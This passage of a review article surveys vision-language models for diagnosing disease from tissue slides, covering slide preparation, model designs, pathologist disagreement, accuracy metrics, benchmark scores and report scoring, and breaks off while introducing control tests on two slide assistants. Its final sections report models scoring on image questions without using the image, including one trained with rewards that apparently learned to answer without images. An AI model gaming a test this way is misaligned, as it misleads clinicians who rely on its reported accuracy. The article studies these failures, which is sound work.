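# Reliability and validation of vision-language models for diagnosis from tissue slides

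## What are these models, and what does it mean to trust one with a diagnosis?

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue. A pathologist examines a stained slice on a glass slide, or a digital scan of it, and writes a report that guides treatment. In the last few years, research groups have built vision-language models to help with this work. A vision-language model takes images and text together and either generates text or matches the two, so it can name a tumour, answer a typed question about a slide or draft the report. How far a hospital can trust the answer depends on the model, but also on what affected the slide's appearance, what counts as the right answer and what happens after a wrong one.

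### From biopsy to report

A biopsy is a small piece of tissue that a doctor takes from a suspicious lump. In *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) follow a biopsy through the laboratory and show that almost every step can introduce features into the final image that have nothing to do with the disease. The instrument used to take the biopsy may crush or burn the tissue. Technicians then fix the tissue in a formaldehyde solution, which cross-links the proteins and halts decay; too little fixation distorts the cells. They set the tissue in paraffin wax, and its position in the wax determines which plane appears on the slide. Next they cut slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. Cell nuclei overlap in a slice that is too thick, and a thin slice can fold.

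Unstained tissue is mostly transparent, so laboratories routinely stain it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). This colours nuclei blue-purple, and the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. The exact shades differ between laboratories and drift over time within each one, even where machines do the staining. A cover glass is then placed over the tissue, sometimes trapping an air bubble.

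A scanner then turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, a digital scan of the entire slide. One scan can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and take up more than 10 gigabytes. The file stores the image at several resolutions so a viewer can zoom in and out, as on an online map. Scanners also introduce differences between images. At 40× magnification, each pixel may span 0.5 thousandths of a millimetre on one scanner and 0.25 on another, and scanners that stitch the image together from tiles can leave visible seams.

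Most of this is at worst a nuisance for a pathologist, who can usually ask for a fresh slice from the same block. A model typically has to work from a single file. Scanning alone does little to impair human diagnosis. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology*, a meta-analysis, reports 98.3% agreement between diagnoses from scans and from glass slides across 24 studies, ignoring differences with no clinical importance. In nearly all of these studies, the same pathologist read both versions, so the figure is some evidence about scans but very little about whether two pathologists agree.

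Before looking at the slide, the pathologist checks the patient's history and what the specimen looked like to the naked eye. The pathologist then surveys the tissue's overall architecture at low magnification before examining nuclei and dividing cells up close. Some diagnoses cannot be made from the slide alone. Dammak and colleagues give the example of ulcerative colitis and a form of colitis that accompanies diverticula (pouches in the bowel wall). The same slide can fit either, so the pathologist uses the clinical context to decide. The written report combines all of this, often in phrases that express a degree of certainty, such as "suggestive of" or "consistent with", and may recommend further tests. A model that receives only the slide therefore lacks some of the information on which the report is based.

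### Patches and features

A full-resolution scan is far too large for an ordinary model to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. A scan of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels holds about 200,000 patches of 224 by 224 pixels, though much of the scan is blank glass. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) say a typical diagnostic slide has tens of thousands of patches.

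An image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. Developers train encoders in two main ways, on images with captions or on images alone, according to *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025). In image-only training, two copies of a network receive differently altered versions of the same patch, and one copy learns to reproduce the other's output. Training on many millions of patches this way yields features that change little when the colours shift or part of the patch is missing. UNI, a widely used image-only encoder, learned from over 100 million patches.

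Diagnosing the whole slide requires another component to combine the features of all patches. A tumour may occupy only a few patches, so a plain average could hide its features. This component therefore commonly learns a weight for each patch, with only the slide's overall diagnosis as the training signal.

The encoder limits what every later component can do. As Zhang and colleagues point out, later components can reweight what an encoder has captured, but they cannot remove a confounding signal. They also cannot add information the encoder missed. If two diseases produce nearly identical features, later language processing will not separate them.

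### Three kinds of system

**Contrastive models** learn to match images with captions. An image encoder and a text encoder convert each image and caption into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. During training, the model computes the similarity of every image in a batch to every caption, usually as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. *From Classification to Cross-Modal Understanding* (2025) reports that CLIP, the general-purpose original, was trained this way on roughly 400 million captioned images. PLIP and CONCH are versions for pathology, and CONCH is also trained to write captions.

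To classify a patch, the user writes each candidate diagnosis as a short text, and the model picks the text most similar to the patch. This requires no further training, which is a large part of the appeal. But the model can only choose from the list, so if the true diagnosis is missing, it still returns the most similar text.

**Pathology assistants** produce free text. They connect an image encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that converts image features into the kind of input the language model normally receives for words. They are much larger than contrastive models. *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* (2025) gives about 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for the contrastive model CONCH and about 7 billion for the assistant Quilt-LLaVA.

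*Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) describes an open example, ANTONI-α. Two existing pathology models, Virchow and PRISM, supply the slide's features. The projector has 256 learned "queries", each of which computes a weighted mixture of those features. Every slide, whatever its size, therefore reaches the language model as 256 word-like units of 3,072 numbers each, so fewer than 800,000 numbers represent a file of several gigabytes. The developers first trained only the projector, keeping the language model frozen (unchanged), then trained both together on conversations about slides.

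The image encoder usually stays frozen during training. Zhang and colleagues call this a computational necessity for slide-level assistants, since adjusting the encoder would mean sending corrections back through tens of thousands of patches per slide. This is less of a constraint for assistants that look at single patches or regions. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* introduced one such assistant, PathChat, which joins UNI to a language model of 13 billion parameters and was trained on over 450,000 instructions. According to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, the second stage of PathChat's training adjusts the entire model, including the encoder.

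This design does not guarantee that a given sentence in the output depends on the image. The language model predicts plausible words from the question and the projected image features, and sometimes it can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

**Agents** examine a slide in several steps. According to *PathoSage* (2026), an ordinary assistant goes straight from input to answer, while an agent selects regions, may call other software, and gathers evidence before reaching a conclusion. SlideSeek, PathFinder, PathAgent and CPathAgent are all agents.

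In *JevNavAgent*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. The agent starts from a thumbnail of the slide, which preserves the layout of the tissue but loses the shapes of nuclei and the smallest metastases (secondary tumours). Ordinary code lists up to 32 places to look next: a closer view inside the current field, a neighbouring field at the same magnification, or a new part of the slide. The model then outputs a probability of stopping, a score for each candidate view and a probability for each possible answer. The code moves to the next view, and the loop repeats until the model stops or runs out of permitted views.

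Deciding when to stop examining a slide is hard for an agent. One clear view of a tumour is enough to call a slide cancerous, but calling it clean requires ruling out every suspicious region, so clean slides should take more views. Wu and colleagues tested agents based on frontier models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, on 129 lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16, a public test for breast cancer metastases. These agents stopped after about 3.6 views on average, whether or not the slide contained a tumour. JevNavAgent, which was allowed 12 views, averaged 10.3 on slides with tumours and 11.8 on slides without. That difference is in the right direction, but a dozen small views still cover little of a slide at the magnification needed to see cells clearly.

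### Who decides what the right answer is?

Checking a model's answers requires a reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as correct. In pathology this is nearly always the opinion of one or more pathologists, and pathologists disagree more than an outsider might expect.

In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight specialists, with a median of 34 years' experience, independently read scans of 792 skin lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals had suspected of being melanoma. All eight gave the same diagnosis in 424 cases, or 53.5%. At least five agreed in 720 cases, and for the other 72 the study adopted the diagnosis of its most experienced reader. Unanimous agreement was least common for melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, occurring in 10 of 73 cases.

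The panel's verdict differed from the hospital's original diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. A model that matched the panel on every lesion would therefore score only about 85% against the original hospital diagnoses, which are what most archives contain. Another model that had learned the local pathologists' habits could score higher.

These lesions were chosen because they were difficult, so the figure does not apply to ordinary work. The ASCO Post reported an analysis that weighted disagreement by how common each breast diagnosis is among women aged 50 to 59. It estimated that pathologists would disagree on about 8% of single breast biopsy slides, and on only about 3% of those that are benign without abnormal-looking cells. Disagreement is concentrated in the borderline categories. A second opinion from a model would be most useful there, but its score is also least meaningful for those cases.

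Differences between pathologists also complicate comparisons between hospitals. If a model does worse at a second hospital, the model may have failed there, or the pathologists who set that hospital's reference standard may use different diagnostic thresholds. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing an AI system on prostate biopsies, addresses this by having one lead pathologist re-read a representative subset of slides from every hospital. A simpler problem is that the diagnosis on file may come from a different block of tissue than the test slide, in which case the image doesn't show what the diagnosis was based on.

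### What the accuracy figures mean

If the reference standard is sound, sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A pathologist looking at a flagged slide needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are cancer. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are cancer-free.

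Take 1,000 biopsies of which 10% contain cancer, and a model with 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 63 | 159 |
| Cleared | 4 | 837 | 841 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 159 cases the model flags, 96 are cancer, so only about 60% of its positive calls are right. It misses 4 cancers. Its negative predictive value is 99.5%, but this is high partly because 90% of the cases were free of cancer to begin with.

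Sensitivity and specificity describe the model on a given kind of case. Predictive value depends on the mix of cases as well:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of cases with cancer. With the same model and a prevalence of 50%, as in many test sets, 93% of positive calls are right. At 1% prevalence it is 12%. A developer can thus report an honest figure from a balanced test set that bears no resemblance to what a screening clinic would see.

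The rates in the example are close to published averages. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (McGenity, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 48 studies of AI on whole-slide images and found a mean sensitivity of 96.3% and a mean specificity of 93.3%. The literature search dates from June 2022, before the current assistants existed. The averages are probably too high, because 99 of the 100 studies in the wider review had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias or with doubts about applicability.

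Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, can hide many missed cancers. Wu and colleagues report 69.8% accuracy and 93.75% specificity for JevNavAgent on CAMELYON16, whose test set has 49 slides with metastases and 80 without. These figures imply that the agent cleared 75 of the 80 clean slides but recognised only about 15 of the 49 with cancer, a sensitivity of roughly 31%. A program that called every slide clean would reach 62% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.

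### What is the model for?

No one can judge whether 96% and 93% are good enough without knowing the intended use, meaning the exact task, tissue, user and setting. The same software can have several uses, and the same mistake can do far more harm in one than in another.

Teaching carries the least risk, because a wrong explanation misleads a trainee but does not directly determine any patient's treatment. Expert review of the model's answers on well-understood cases would provide most of the validation needed. Search carries slightly more risk. The model retrieves similar slides from an archive and the pathologist judges the resemblance herself, so the main thing to measure is how often the top results share the query slide's diagnosis, including for diseases with few examples in the archive.

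Using a model to draft a report is riskier than it looks. A pathologist still signs the report, but a fluent draft can include a finding that is not on the slide or leave out one that is, and omissions are hard to notice. An overall score for text quality will not reveal these errors. Validation has to count errors statement by statement and include pathologists working with the drafts, because safety depends on them catching the model's mistakes.

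A model used as a second check reads a case after the pathologist and flags disagreements. Its value depends on whether it catches cancers the pathologist missed. If the pathologist and the model each miss 4% of cancers, and their misses are independent, about 1 cancer in 600 gets past both. But if they miss the same faint lesions, the check only adds false alarms. The model's sensitivity is 96% in both situations, so a test of its value as a second check must include cancers that pathologists missed.

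In triage, the model's output determines which slides a pathologist reads first. In the worked example, 159 cases move to the front and 841 wait, including 4 with cancer. If the pathologist eventually reads every case with equal care, the harm is delay. But she may well read the "probably benign" cases faster, and only a study in a working laboratory can show whether she does.

The highest level on the scale is diagnosis without review. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose a limited form in which the AI acts alone on cases that meet defined criteria and supports a clinician on the rest. The most important measure is then the share of missed cancers among the cases the model releases. In the example, it is 4 in 841, or about 1 in 210, and nobody would look at the released slides again. The model would also have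 to recognise which cases it can handle alone, which depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 released cases contains a missed cancer, a laboratory would need about 3,000 released cases in a row without a miss. Each case would need a reference diagnosis more dependable than a single pathologist's reading.

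## How accurate are current models on good-quality images?

Most published accuracy figures come from sharp, well-stained images that an expert chose because they show a disease clearly. The best general-purpose models of 2026 answer about three-quarters of multiple-choice questions about such images correctly. They do worse when they have to name the disease without a list of options, and much smaller specialised models often beat them on whole slides. Reports are the hardest output to score, because a report can match the reference almost word for word and still give the wrong diagnosis.

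### Multiple-choice questions

The best-known result in the field in 2024 came from a test of 105 questions. For each question, PathChat, the assistant described earlier, saw a single region that a pathologist had selected and picked the diagnosis from a list. It got 82 right (78.1%) from the image alone and 94 (89.5%) when also given some clinical context. Because the test was so small, the margin of error on the first figure is about 8 percentage points either way. Larger tests followed, along with assistants that take in whole slides and a commercial version of PathChat, called PathChat DX, which its developer has taken to US regulators.

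One of the larger tests is PathMMU, with 33,428 multiple-choice questions on 24,067 images. According to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), PathMMU's developers collected images and captions from PubMed, textbooks, teaching videos and experts' Twitter posts, had GPT-4V expand the captions, and generated questions from the result. Seven pathologists then reviewed the roughly 12,000 questions in the validation and test sets. Answers are easy to mark because each question has one correct option, but the reference standard is based on the original captions, which are weaker evidence than a panel's diagnosis.

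The July 2026 comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, covers 18 models on PathMMU and four other existing tests. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with the image shown:

| Model | Average | PathMMU, full test | Path-VQA (yes/no) | MedXpertQA, pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 76.0 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
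| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 68.9 |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 57.8 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.3 | 60.4 | 68.8 | 28.7 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 55.4 | 62.9 | 55.3 | 16.7 |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 46.1 | 42.2 | 57.3 | 21.1 |
| Random guessing | 32.2 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 21.3 |

The other 12 models averaged between 41.3% and 54.5%. They were LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3 (8B and 38B), Llama-3.2-11B, Gemma-3 (12B and 27B), HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Lingshu-7B.

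The two commercial general-purpose models outscore every model built for pathology. The gap is widest on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, where Patho-R1-7B did worse than random guessing. However, *Patho-R1* (2025), which introduced the model, used only 90 pathology questions from MedXpertQA, so this test provides limited evidence. The averages also slightly overstate every model's ability, because two of the five tests consist of yes/no questions, on which random guessing scores 50%, and because the models keep much of their scores when the image is withheld.

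Open models matter to hospitals that cannot send patient images to an outside company. *PathVLM-Eval* (Gilal, Zegour and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 60 open models, and no commercial ones, on three of PathMMU's five parts. Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct scored highest at 64.0%, just ahead of InternVL2.5-38B at 62.7%. Larger models did not always score higher. Mini-InternVL-Chat-4B-V1.5, with 4 billion parameters, scored 52.3%, well above the 39.3% of the older LLaVA-v1.5-13B, which has 13 billion.

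The overall score of 64.0% is an average of six columns, which cover each part of the test in full and a small "tiny" subset of each part. Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct averaged about 71% on the tiny subsets and only 57% on the full sets, so any quoted PathMMU score needs to specify the version. Scores also depend on the marking software. On the tiny PubMed subset, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scored 47.3% with the software that Gilal and colleagues used and 6.4% with another package. Guessing would score roughly 25%, so the second package was presumably failing to read the model's answers.

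An overlapping group at Sichuan University has tested newer models in a setting closer to how pathologists train. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 436 cases from a hospital's teaching library. Four pathologists had chosen the pictures for each case, typically five of the same lesion at increasing magnification. The model also received the body site when it was known. Each question offered ten diagnoses, including any classic look-alikes of the disease.

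Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the correct option 78.3% of the time, Claude Haiku 5.5 61.0% and GPT-5.6-luna 57.3%. GPT-5.6-sol scored between the highest and lowest of these. The best of 28 open models, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 50.6%. No commercial model got more than 61.7% of cases right under all ten orderings of the options, so some correct answers were partly luck.

In the same study, the models also gave diagnoses in their own words, without answer options. An exact match earned full marks, and another disease of the same family earned half. The table shows these scores and the share of malignant or in situ (not yet invasive) cases that each model called benign or non-neoplastic in a separate four-way question. The atlas columns are for a second set of 800 cases, which the group assembled from published pathology atlases. All figures are percentages.

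| Model | Open diagnosis, teaching | Open diagnosis, atlas | Missed malignancy, teaching | Missed malignancy, atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.2 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43.9 | 28.8 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 43.5 | 27.6 | 19.4 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.5 | 19.8 | 33.6 | 46.4 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 34.7 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.7 | 18.6 | 45.1 | 44.0 |

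The open-diagnosis scores are probably too low, because the software that marked the answers was stricter than human graders. On 297 answers marked by both, the mean mark was 0.32 from the software and 0.49 from people. The missed malignancies are harder to discount. Missing one cancer in nine on textbook pictures would be poor performance for any diagnostic tool. A low miss rate alone doesn't make a model accurate either. Qwen2-VL-7B missed only 3.3% of malignancies, but it called 89.9% of the benign and non-neoplastic cases malignant or borderline.

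The models also make mistakes on healthy tissue, so the difficulty of recognizing disease may not be the only reason for their errors. For *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models*, Mavrych, Yousef and colleagues (2026) photographed 48 slides of normal epithelial, connective, muscle and nervous tissue at three magnifications, producing 144 images. In June and July 2025 they asked four chatbots to name the tissue, describe a marked structure and give its function. Three professors graded the answers from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) without knowing which model had written each one.

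Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged a grade of 3.35, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Copilot each averaged 2.76, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.55. About 80% of Gemini's grades were 3 or 4, compared with about 51% of Claude's. The version string printed for Claude dates from June 2024, so the model tested may have been older than Claude Sonnet 4. In an earlier study, chatbots answered 90% to 92% of written histology questions correctly, which suggests that the models' weakness is in interpreting images rather than in knowledge of histology.

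That weakness was still present in the July 2026 comparison, which included 600 new questions from a private teaching atlas. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about cell shape but only 53.3% of the questions about which tissue or organ the picture showed. For Gemini-3-Pro the figures were 82.5% and 68.3%.

Rankings can change within a year, so scores should be reported with the model version. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) used 208 examination images from an Australian medical school, 99 of them histopathology and the rest radiology and surgical anatomy. An answer counted only if the model got it right in all three attempts. In November 2025, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini-2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet-4.5 41.8% and Grok-4 34.6%. A year later, a newer Claude model scored higher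 than two OpenAI models and led the CaseScope test, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Classification

In a classification test, the model assigns a slide or patch one of a fixed set of labels, and its answer is compared with the label on file. The most recent figures come from *One state, many questions* (Ge and Qiu, 2026), which uses The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour slides. The cancer type labels come from TCGA's clinical tables, and gpt-6-luna extracted the labels for findings such as necrosis (dead tissue) and grade from the original pathology reports. Ge and Qiu built Opsis-S, one of the systems compared, so they have a stake in the result.

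| Accuracy, % | Cancer type (32 options) | Necrosis | Breast cancer grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 12 | 66 | 48 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 12 | 47 | 33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11 | 61 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 56 | 59 |
| PRISM2, text prompts only | 71 | 75 | 70 |
| TITAN, text prompts only | 88 | 69 | 48 |
| Classifier trained for each question | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Opsis-S | 94 | 83 | 69 |

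The first two columns are based on up to 1,393 slides and the last on up to 170. TITAN and PRISM2 are pathology models that encode the whole slide and can answer text prompts without further training. The trained classifier in the second-to-last row, an older and much simpler kind of model that learns one question at a time, beats every general-purpose model in the table on all three tasks. All the scores may be somewhat inflated because many pathology models have used TCGA slides in training.

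Opus 5.5 lost even though it can recognise dead tissue. When shown single patches, it scored a necrotic patch higher than a non-necrotic one 97% of the time, and gpt-6-sol did so 91% of the time. But for the slide questions, Opus received only a thumbnail and six patches from each slide, and a typical slide in this collection has about 14,000.

Letting the models choose their own views did not help. On 189 questions about 29 breast cancer slides, Opus 5.5 and gpt-6-sol scored about 60% this way, below the 67% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The same two models reached 78% to 79% when they could query Opsis-S, which processes thousands of patches per slide. Opsis-S has only 10 million parameters on top of its image encoder, so the large models mostly lacked coverage of the slide.

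The gap is smaller on individual cells, where coverage is not an issue. Opus 5.5 assigned 71.5% of marked breast cells to the right broad class, compared with 80.4% for CellViT++, a model trained on that dataset.

### Reports

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) describes REG 2025, an international competition in writing reports from whole slides. Its organisers, Lee, Oh and colleagues, assembled 10,494 pairs of slides and reports covering seven organs, from five institutions in South Korea, Japan, India, Türkiye and Germany. Hospitals write reports very differently, so the organisers converted them to one short template giving the organ, procedure, type of lesion and, where applicable, grade. They left out anything not visible on the slide.

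Teams trained their systems on 8,494 pairs and then generated reports for two sets of 1,000 slides. Half of the second set came from the German hospital, which had supplied no training data. Each report received a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.15 × (ROUGE + BLEU) + 0.40 × keyword score + 0.30 × embedding score

ROUGE and BLEU measure how closely the words and word order of the generated report match those of the reference. The keyword score is the number of medical keywords that appear in both reports, divided by the number that appear in either. The embedding score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a language model produces from the two reports.

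An invented example shows why word overlap is not enough. Suppose the reference reads "Sections show breast tissue with no evidence of invasive carcinoma" and the model writes "Sections show breast tissue with evidence of invasive carcinoma". The version of ROUGE used here is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences. That sequence includes all nine of the model's words and nine of the reference's ten, so the score is 2 × (1 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.95. BLEU, which counts matching runs of one to four words, is about 0.67. The model has diagnosed a cancer that isn't there, yet a correct answer in different words would have scored lower. A keyword score may not reveal the error either, since "breast" and "invasive carcinoma" appear in both sentences. Lee and colleagues added the embedding score partly because of such negations.

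Twenty-four teams submitted reports. The winning team, ICGI, scored 0.840 overall, and the average team scored 0.59 on the first test set and 0.65 on the second. ICGI's system passed features from a pathology image encoder to a text decoder that could produce only certain word sequences, rather than using a large chatbot.

It is hard to say what an average score of 0.84 means for a patient. In one prostate biopsy, the tumour made up 5% of the tissue. Three teams found the cancer and graded it correctly but put the tumour at 15%, 50% and 90%, and all three scored about 0.975. Four other teams reported no tumour and scored around 0.4. As the organisers point out, the scores rank these errors sensibly. But if a missed cancer scores 0.4, an average of 0.84 could mean that 27 of every 100 reports missed a cancer and the rest were perfect, or that all 100 had small flaws.

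The systems also tended to give more definite diagnoses than the pathologists. They often diagnosed atypical ductal hyperplasia, a borderline breast lesion, as ductal carcinoma in situ, and often gave a firm diagnosis of a different cancer when the pathologists' diagnosis was "favor adenosquamous carcinoma."

*Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT* (Tran, Schmidle and colleagues, 2025) had pathologists read the reports, which is the alternative to scoring them with a formula. HistoGPT is a model for skin biopsies, built from 15,129 slides of 6,705 patients in Munich, and it can read several slides from one patient at once. Its reports contained about 64% of the dermatological keywords in the originals. A text-only model trained on the same reports managed about 44%, so a large part of the keyword score comes from patterns common to skin reports.

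In a blinded comparison of 100 cases, two dermatopathologists saw no difference between HistoGPT's report and the human-written one about 45% of the time and preferred HistoGPT's about 15% of the time. The developers had given the model the correct diagnosis beforehand, so the comparison tested how well it describes a known disease. When HistoGPT had to find the diagnosis itself among more than 150 possibilities, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) was between 0.44 and 0.48 out of 1. The score was 0.98 when the model only had to distinguish basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer in the collection, from everything else.

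Pathologists at three other hospitals then graded reports that HistoGPT had written without such help, using a scale from 0 to 5 on which 3 or more meant that any errors had no clinical impact. At the Mayo Clinic, the reports on 24 of 25 basal cell carcinomas scored 5, but those on both melanomas scored 0. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, only 13 of 50 reports scored 3 or more. HistoGPT had often called a solid basal cell carcinoma superficial, and Dutch guidelines recommend treating superficial ones without surgery. Translating the reports from German into English also introduced some errors.

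Expert grading is slow, and it needs someone who knows the right answer. Chen, Meng and Su (2026), in *PathGLS*, propose a score that needs neither a reference report nor a pathologist. It has three parts:

- **Grounding.** Software extracts the medical terms from the report and compares each one with every patch of the slide, using the contrastive model PLIP. Each term keeps its best match, and the grounding score is the average of these.
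- **Logic.** A language model estimates how likely it is that the report's findings contradict its diagnosis. The score is 1 minus the average over the most contradictory pairs, so that many harmless sentences cannot dilute one bad contradiction.
- **Stability.** The model writes the report again after a change in the slide's stain colours, and once more after a prompt with a false clinical history. The less the text changes, the higher the score.

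The total is 0.4 × grounding + 0.3 × logic + 0.3 × stability. Chen and colleagues compared it with an expert-defined ranking of errors by clinical severity and found a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Gemini 3.0 Pro judged the reports instead, the correlation was 0.39. Chen and colleagues do not say how many reports or experts these figures are based on.

PathGLS detects some errors that word-overlap metrics miss. When the team reversed the findings in a description of endometrial cysts, the altered text still scored 0.78 on BLEU but only 0.30 on PathGLS. However, the grounding score checks only terms that appear in the report, so leaving out a tumour does not lower it. It is also limited by how accurately PLIP interprets images. In the HistoGPT study, PLIP labelled nearly every basal cell carcinoma as superficial. The same mistake lowered HistoGPT's results at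 Radboud, and a checker with that bias would have missed it. PathGLS may help identify reports that need a closer look, but it cannot confirm that a diagnosis is correct.

### What curated images leave out

In most of these tests, someone has already found the disease. The images in PathChat's test and in CaseScope show the relevant region, so they don't test whether a model can find it. The gap between Opus 5.5's necrosis results on single patches and on whole slides shows how much error such tests can miss.

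Real cases are also larger than those in the tests. An operation can produce dozens of slides, which the pathologist has to reconcile in one report. In REG 2025, by contrast, the organisers split any slide that held several specimens into separate images, each with its own diagnosis. HistoGPT is unusual in processing all of a patient's slides together.

By contrast, testing models without a clinical history probably underestimates how well they would do in use. PathChat scored 11 points higher when it had some clinical context. In CaseScope, deleting the line that named the body site lowered the accuracy of 25 of the 28 open models, by up to 9.4 points. HistoGPT did badly on re-excisions, where a surgeon has removed more tissue around an earlier tumour and the slide is hard to interpret without that history.

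The mix of diseases can bias a score in either direction. CaseScope's teaching set has 390 diseases in 436 cases, so most appear only once. In HistoGPT's Munich archive, 870 of the 6,705 patients have basal cell carcinoma. A model that is good at common diseases and poor at rare ones would do better on that archive than on the teaching set. REG 2025 has a more realistic spread, but its organisers removed slides with technical faults and then slides with borderline diagnoses, which pathologists disagree on most. The removed slides made up 15.4% of the collection.

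## Do the answers come from the slide?

A model can answer a question about a slide correctly without using the slide. The simplest way to find out how often this happens is to ask the question again without the image. Without it, the strongest general-purpose models score more than 20 percentage points lower but keep about 70% of their original score. The score of SlideChat, an assistant built for whole slides, barely drops.

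### How a model can score without looking

One shortcut is to answer from disease frequency. In the TCGA test described earlier, always giving the most common answer about necrosis was correct for 66% of slides. A language model trained on medical text has learned many such frequencies.

The wording of a question can also give the answer away. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asked for the grade of a lung tumour "showing moderate differentiation", which is what grade 2 means. The length of the answer options can be a clue too. In WSI-Bench, a public set of questions about whole slides, the correct option was the longest one 49% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four options.

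Other patterns are too subtle for a person to spot, but a model can learn them from thousands of training questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the text of a large set of chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Ordinary training does little to discourage this. A model learns by lowering its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the best possible model that ignores the image and the best possible model that uses it differ in average loss by exactly

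I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is also known. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" in 90% of cases, the uncertainty before seeing the image is about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. Even a perfect reading of the image can therefore reduce the loss by only 0.47 bits. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

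### Five control tests

Each of these tests changes one thing and leaves the rest of the question alone.

| Test | What changes | Expected result if the model uses the slide |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The question arrives alone | Accuracy drops, or the model declines |
| Blank image | An empty picture, or features set to zero | Accuracy drops, or the model declines |
| Wrong slide | Another patient's slide replaces the right one | Answers follow the new slide |
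| Shifted options | The same options get different letters | Same diagnosis, new letter |
| "None of the above" | This option replaces the correct one | The model chooses it |

Removing the image and replacing it with a blank one can give quite different results. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions, 100 of them from the pathology set PathVQA. One version had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to questions about images. With the real image, it scored barely higher than the original model (58.8% against 56.5%), but with no image it scored much higher (54.8% against 34.5%). This suggests that it had learned to do without images, but part of the difference may only reflect a greater readiness to answer when no image is provided, because the two versions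 scored 46.3% and 43.5% with a blank grey picture.

The prompt also affects how well a model scores without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when told the image was missing and asked to guess than when asked the question as if the image were there. Developers often use the "guess" prompt to remove questions that don't need an image, but it probably leaves many of them in.

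Another patient's slide is the hardest replacement to detect, because it is a normal input and only its content is different. However, the other patient may have the same disease, in which case the original answer is still correct.

### SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on the public releases of two whole-slide assistants, SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA. They used 1,227 multiple-choice questions from SlideBench, which draws on TCGA slides.

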